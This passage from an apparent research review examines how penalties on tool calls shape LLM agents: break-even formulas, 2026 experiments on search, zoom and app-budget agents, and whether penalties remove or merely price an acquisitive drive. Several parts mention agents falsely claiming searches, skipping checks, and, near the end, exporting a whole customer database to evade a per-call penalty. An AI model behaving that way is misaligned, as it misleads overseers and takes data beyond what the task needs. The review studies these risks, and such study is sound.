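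Liu and colleagues' remedy is a short message after each tool result that tells the model how many calls it has used, how many remain, and how best to use them. With this message and a cap of 10, the model matched its earlier accuracy (12.8%) with 40% fewer searches and 31% lower cost. With a cap of 100, the message raised accuracy to 14.6%. The gains are small, but they appeared in all three models they tested, on all three web research benchmarks. Because the advice changed along with the count, we can't tell from the experiment which one helped.

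### Effort settings

Some developers let users choose how much work a model does. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes five levels from "low" to "max". At lower levels, the model reasons less and makes fewer, shorter tool calls. Anthropic calls the setting a behavioural signal, not a strict limit, so a model on low effort may still work at length on a hard problem.

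The documentation describes the loss at the lowest level as "some capability reduction", without giving a figure there. It is more specific about Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, which is more likely to "skip a search, stop early, or skip a check" at low effort in long agent prompts. A call penalty risks the same failures, which the developer lists here as a known drawback of low effort.

Agents can also save effort by asking questions instead of guessing. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, which covers its coding agent, a model on lower effort tends to ask the user for more context rather than spend tokens working something out. A question takes some of the user's time, but it doesn't replace the missing information with a made-up answer.

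Effort levels show how a finished model responds to an instruction, so they aren't evidence about training penalties. They do have a clear advantage for users, who can raise the level and ask again after a careless answer. Users have no setting that removes a training penalty once it has taught the model to skip checks.

### What should carry over

The break-even rules should hold for any model, because they depend on the agent's chances of being right and the penalty per call, not on model size. GRPO's rescaling and the lack of reward for abstaining should also apply at any size. The damage from a penalty should still depend on what the model remembers. A very large model would probably lose little from a mild penalty on well-known facts. But its memory of last night's football score is no better than a small model's, and the penalty per call matters much more on a question that takes 30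 calls.

The sizes of the effects are much less likely to hold for larger models and longer tasks. OTC cut searches by up to 68%, but its baseline searched unusually often, and SAAS lost 1.5 points on benchmarks where one search is often enough. The nearest test of a penalty on long web research is *DeepDive*, which penalized only redundant searches and found no loss of accuracy. No published experiment seems to have trained the same large model with and without a flat penalty on tasks that need dozens of calls, or measured how such a penalty affects abstention and false claims of having searched.

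In the results from He and colleagues, only the largest model gained consistently from long series of calls, which is a reason not to assume that larger models are safer. A penalty could look harmless on a small model that gains little from extra calls, yet lead a larger model to skip calls it could use well.

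## Does charging for calls remove a drive to acquire, or only set its price?

A penalty on tool calls usually leads agents to make fewer of them. The wider hope was that it would also curb an acquisitive drive, the tendency to gather more than a task requires. But at least three explanations fit the drop in calls, and they predict different behaviour once conditions change.

### Removal, pricing or habit

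One explanation, *removal*, is that training has taken the tendency to acquire out of the model. The penalty applies only during training, when it gradually makes attempts with surplus calls less likely. If the agent still makes fewer calls afterwards, the simplest explanation is that it has become less inclined to call.

Another possibility is *pricing*, in which the agent still tends to gather information but weighs that tendency against the penalty. The penalty formula sets how much reward each call takes away, without making information less useful or attractive. An agent that has learned to do well under this formula has learned when a call is worth the penalty, so it should go back to gathering when the penalty falls relative to the benefit.

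The last possibility is that the agent searched out of *habit* and never had a drive to acquire. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever came before a right answer, and in search training that often included a search. On this view, the agent learned to search much as it learned to put its answer between two markers. The habit changed when the reward changed, and we can't infer from the agent's behavior before or after that change what it would gather in a different setting.

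A small addition to the earlier break-even rule separates these explanations. Let R be the reward for a correct answer, and let v be the value an agent places on a call for its own sake, apart from any help with the answer. An agent that weighs costs against benefits then searches when

R × (p1 − p0) + v > λ,

where p0 and p1 are its chances of being right without and with the search. Under removal, v has fallen to zero. Under pricing, v is still positive but λ outweighs it. Under habit, the agent isn't weighing anything, and the formula doesn't describe it.

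With λ = 0.1 and R = 1, an agent with v = 0 searches when it expects to gain more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, and one with v = 0.04 searches when it expects to gain more than 6. Both search far less than an agent that looks up everything, so their call counts would be similar. The difference becomes clear when λ falls to zero, because the agent with v = 0.04 then searches even when the search can't improve its answer, while the agent with v = 0 has no reason to.

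| Change | Removal | Pricing | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that calls are now free | Useful calls may rise, needless ones stay rare | Needless calls return | Little change |
| Make a correct answer worth more | More calls where they help | More calls where they help, and slightly more elsewhere | Little change |
| Charge for one resource and leave another free | The agent takes what the task requires of the free one | Surplus gathering moves to the free one | Depends on what earned reward in training |

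The removal and habit explanations are hard to tell apart with any of these tests, because both predict that needless calls will stay rare when the penalty is lifted. They differ mostly in whether the agent ever had a drive to acquire.

### When the answer is worth more

Because the penalty is fixed, whether a search is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer. With λ = 0.1 and a correct answer worth 1, a search must raise accuracy by 10 percentage points to offset the penalty. If a correct answer is worth 10, a search must raise accuracy by only 1 percentage point.

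In the earlier example, a guess is right 50% of the time and a search raises that to 55%. At R = 1, guessing earns 0.50 on average and searching earns 0.45. At R = 10, guessing earns 5.0 and searching earns 5.4. The same effect appears across a set of 100 questions where a search would add 40 percentage points of accuracy on 30 questions, 5 points on another 50, and nothing on the remaining 20. With the same penalty, the best policy searches on 30 questions at R = 1 and on 80 at R = 10.

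That jump wouldn't be evidence of a drive, because the calculation that produces it sets v to zero. With v = 0.04, the threshold at R = 10 would be 0.6 points instead of 1, a difference no realistic experiment could detect. Raising the stakes can show whether an agent weighs the penalty. To test whether it wants information for its own sake, an experimenter would have to look at the 20 questions where searching adds nothing and lower the penalty below v.

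The form of the penalty matters too. Under the 0.9 multiplier from *MMSearch-R1*, searching earns 0.9 × p1 × R and guessing earns p0 × R, so the size of R does not affect which earns more. A perfect reward maximiser trained this way would guess on the 50% question however much the answer was worth. If a model made the same number of calls at higher stakes, that would therefore not show that training had removed a drive to acquire.

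All of this makes the strong assumption that the agent generalises as a reward maximiser. Training uses only R = 1 and λ = 0.1. At those values, an agent that weighs the gain from a call against its penalty could earn the same reward as one that follows a rule of thumb, such as searching whenever a question mentions a recent event. The two would behave differently only when the stakes change. Telling the agent that an answer is now worth ten times as much needn't change what it does, unless training has connected such messages with behaviour. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a policy trained in advance can't reliably adapt to the tool prices it meets in use, though this is an argument for planning at run time and not a measurement.

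### Experiments that change the price

The direct test would be to train an agent with a call penalty, remove the penalty, and count how many needless calls return. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Two experiments from 2026 vary the penalty per call or the number of calls allowed at the time of use, but in both, the agents had already trained with a range of values.

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to respond to an effort tag in the prompt, "low" or "high". The agents could search the web, read pages and files, and run Python. The reward compares the number of tool calls an agent makes with an estimate, made before training, of how many the task needs. On a task estimated to need three calls, a fourth lowers the reward for a correct answer by about 23% under the low tag and 11% under the high one.

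On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, the 9-billion-parameter agent made 3.42 calls per question with the low tag and 4.44 with the high one, but the difference in penalty may explain only part of that gap. Ye and colleagues also trained a version with the same penalty for both tags, and it made 4.07 calls with the low tag and 4.91 with the high one. The untrained model made 7.01 and 7.77.

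| 9-billion-parameter model | Calls, low tag | Calls, high tag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.01 | 7.77 | 0.76 |
| Trained, same price for both tags | 4.07 | 4.91 | 0.84 |
| Trained, different prices | 3.42 | 4.44 | 1.02 |

So most of the difference between the tags comes from the ordinary meaning of the words. The different penalties account for perhaps 0.2 calls, which is within the variation between runs. They may have affected accuracy more, since the high tag's lead over the low tag grew from 1.4 to 4.0 points, but failed attempts also earned more partial credit under the high tag.

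An automated judge classed 58% of the calls removed at the low setting as repeats of earlier calls, 20% as bringing no new information, and 21% as necessary. Before training, 15.6% of attempts ran until they hit the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer. After training, 1.4% reached the limit. This looks much more like a loop that the model couldn't leave than a drive to acquire information, since repeating a query brings in nothing new.

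In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) come closer to removing a penalty on resource use. They trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing Python. Each agent had a budget for one resource: turns, tokens, or calls to the apps. At every turn, the prompt stated the total budget and how much was left. Under the simplest of their rewards, a solved task earned 1 if the agent stayed within budget and 0 if it didn't, so use within the budget carried no penalty.

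Agents trained with such rewards adjusted to unseen budgets, including some outside the training range, and did so on a different benchmark without retraining. This is evidence against the claim that trained policies can't adapt, at least to new limits. An agent trained only on task success saw the same budget messages but used about the same amount whatever the limit was. Stating a constraint therefore had little effect unless training had attached consequences to it, which is a reason to doubt that an agent trained with an ordinary call penalty would respond if told that the penalty no longer applied.

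When Lamb and colleagues gave the 9-billion-parameter agents a larger allowance of app calls, the number of calls they made changed comparatively little and depended much more on the difficulty of the task. Under the simplest reward, extra calls within the limit carried no penalty, so an agent with a strong drive to make calls should have made more.

When the budget counted turns but not app calls, the agents packed more calls into each turn. Three of the trained agents made about 1.9 calls per turn with a 10-turn budget and 1.5 to 1.6 with a 32-turn budget, while the agent trained only on task success made about one. Pricing predicts this shift towards the uncounted resource, but the shift isn't evidence that the agents made more calls than they needed. Ten turns at 1.9 calls each is only 19 calls, the prompt included a suggestion to combine calls, and combining them is a sensible way to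 finish the same task in fewer turns.

### A switch for calling tools

A model that rarely calls tools may still have whatever makes it call them. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, compared a model's internal activity on prompts where it was likely to call a tool and prompts where it wasn't. The average difference is a direction in that activity, and adding more or less of it while the model runs changes how often the model calls tools, without any training.

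Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of questions at first, on 82% with the direction added, and on none with it subtracted. Four other models, with quite different starting rates, also went to zero or to 100%. With the direction added, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions about obscure subjects rose from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. The new searches were mainly on questions it couldn't answer from memory, so adding the direction didn't just make it search indiscriminately.

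A model that almost never searches can therefore still be able to search properly. But that ability doesn't show a drive to search, and none of these models had been trained with a call penalty. The method would be useful for testing whether a penalty removes the drive. An experimenter could find the direction before penalty training, then check afterwards whether the same push along it brings back the same calls, especially the needless ones.

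Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call: Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*, found a built-in bias towards calling tools in six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They split each model's internal activity into features and identified those associated with calling a tool and those associated with asking the user for missing information. When the two sets of features were equally active, the models still tended to call. Cancelling this bias made five of the six models 4 to 17 points more accurate on requests where they should not call a tool, with little loss of accuracy where a call was needed.

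A positive v would look like a constant lean towards calling from inside a model, but their example fits habit better than a drive to acquire. When a request to play music left out the song and the device, a model called Spotify instead of asking which song the user meant. It favoured calling even though only the question could have supplied the missing information.

### Excess that a reward created, and calls that faded without a charge

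The chemistry agent in *One Policy Is Enough* made almost six times the calls it needed when extra calls carried no penalty. Its reward explains the excess, so the result is weak evidence for a drive to acquire that a penalty only holds back. The reward measured recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made, so another call could raise the reward but never lower it. The reward did not depend on the answer, so the agent was not penalized for failing to give one.

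Before training, the model's precision and recall were about equal, at 85% and 86%, which means it made roughly as many calls as the reference list contained. After a hundred training steps, only a fifth of its calls matched a tool on the list, so the training reward caused the excess calls.

The agents penalized for calls outside the list were trained in separate runs from the same untrained model, so the penalty prevented excess calls from developing rather than removing an existing habit. Nobody took the agent that called too much, trained it down to the calls it needed, and then withdrew the penalty to see how quickly the excess returned. That experiment would help show whether any drive to acquire survives a penalty.

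Agents can also learn to make fewer tool calls when calls carry no penalty. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter agent that could already zoom in on parts of an image and trained it further on questions about spatial relations, such as which object a person is facing. They rewarded only correct answers and excluded attempts that ran out of turns, so that long attempts wouldn't count as failures. The share of attempts that used the zoom tool still fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%.

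| Training | Attempts using the tool, start → end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool forbidden throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Encouragement of varied attempts | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Varied attempts, tool forbidden | 0% | 57.8% |

The same agent ended with a call rate of 2% or 100% depending on the reward, while its accuracy differed by no more than a point. This fits a habit better than a general drive to gather information, which should have kept the call rate from falling and appeared in both image and search training. Instead, outcome-only training reduced calls here but increased redundant searches in the search experiments. This is probably because a Wikipedia search often turns a wrong answer into a right one, while zooming rarely did on these questions.

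The decline doesn't rule out a hidden penalty on tool use. Attempts that use the tool are longer and have more steps that can go wrong, and Kim and colleagues suspect that this favoured direct answers. If so, it would act like a small penalty that nobody had written down. Zooming is also a weak stand-in for acquisition, since the agent already has the whole image.

When Kim and colleagues encouraged varied attempts for only the first 60 steps, accuracy still reached 62.5%, which suggests that a training pressure can have effects that last after it is removed. The tool mattered while the agent was learning, even though the agent had almost stopped using it by the end, so the final call count is a poor measure of what the calls contributed.

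Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured that contribution directly. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a zoom tool and a reward for correct answers. At regular intervals they tested each one with the tool and without it. The difference in accuracy breaks down as

gain − harm,

where the gain is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool and right with it, and the harm is the share that it gets right without the tool and wrong with it. Both parts include questions on which the model had the tool but didn't call it, because the mere description of a tool in the prompt can throw a model off. One of the untrained models lost 5.8 points just from seeing the description.

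Training mostly reduced the harm from tool calls, while the gain from them levelled off or shrank. More than 70% of the measured change came from improvement that also appeared without the tool. A raw count of calls doesn't distinguish harmful calls from useful ones, so it falls whether the agent improves by dropping harmful calls or gets worse by dropping useful ones.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model still failed, with or without the tool, on 370 of the harder questions that it had failed at the start. On 271 of them, it hadn't called the tool even when it could. Two of the researchers examined a random 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. Of 99 calls it did make, 52 zoomed in on the wrong part of the image. A model driven to acquire visual detail would probably not have skipped so many useful calls.

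Together, these experiments favour habit as the explanation, at least for models of this size on tasks of this kind. Call rates rose or fell within about a hundred training steps, depending on what was rewarded, and many calls acquired nothing. The evidence against removal and pricing is weaker, because no experiment established that a drive existed before the penalty was introduced.

### What a fall in calls can't prove

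If a penalised agent guesses more, or claims a search it never ran, that doesn't show that its drive to acquire information has survived and shifted to other behaviour. An agent without that drive (v = 0) still gives up five points of accuracy on the 50% question, because the penalty for searching is larger than the reward the search would add. False reports don't require a hidden drive either, since the usual rewards don't depend on whether an agent reports its calls truthfully.

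A call count near zero doesn't show that a penalty has removed the drive to acquire, either. Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC, the penalty that Wang and colleagues designed, and trained a 27-billion-parameter model with it. After step 300 the model made 0.01 calls per attempt. It had dropped needed calls along with needless ones, so it hadn't learned restraint. Once no attempt includes a call, the training algorithm has no call to reinforce or discourage, and the count stays at zero whether or not any drive to make calls remains. The same penalty didn't cause this collapse in the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models.

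Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Removal, pricing and habit all predict fewer calls under a penalty, and all three allow accuracy to fall too, so observing either result does little to distinguish them. The odds would shift if needless calls returned after the penalty was removed, or if the agent gathered more than it needed of a resource the penalty didn't cover.

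### Is searching for facts anything like seeking power?

One could object that the question rests on a confusion between over-search and power-seeking. Power-seeking, in the sense that worries people about AI agents, means gaining access, resources or control that would help with many different goals. Querying a 2018 copy of Wikipedia gives an agent none of these. The passages disappear when the attempt ends, nobody else loses anything, and the agent is no harder to correct afterwards. On this view, we can learn only about wasteful question answering from a study of over-search.

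But the same reward could shape both, because an outcome-only reward doesn't distinguish between looking up a birthday and requesting administrator rights. Training reinforces either one if it sometimes turns a failure into a success and doesn't lower the reward. Chen and colleagues' results slightly support a shared mechanism. The direction they extracted from search, calculator and Python calls also suppressed calls to other tools, including e-mail and SQL (a language for querying databases), about as well as directions made for each of those tools.

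That support is limited. Chen and colleagues measured how much the model's tendency to call tools fell on prompts that plainly required an e-mail or a database query. They didn't test whether a model that searches too much also asks for more access than it needs. "Could shape both" remains a conjecture about training, and the results from small search agents don't confirm it.

If the conjecture is right, a call penalty is a poor defence, because it depends on the number of calls and not on how much each one retrieves. Suppose an agent can answer a question about three customers by looking up three records or by exporting the entire customer database in one call, with a 90% chance of being right either way. At λ = 0.1 per call, the three lookups earn an average reward of 0.6 and the export earns 0.8. The penalty then trains the agent to take far more data than the task needs, while its lower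 call count would make it look more restrained.
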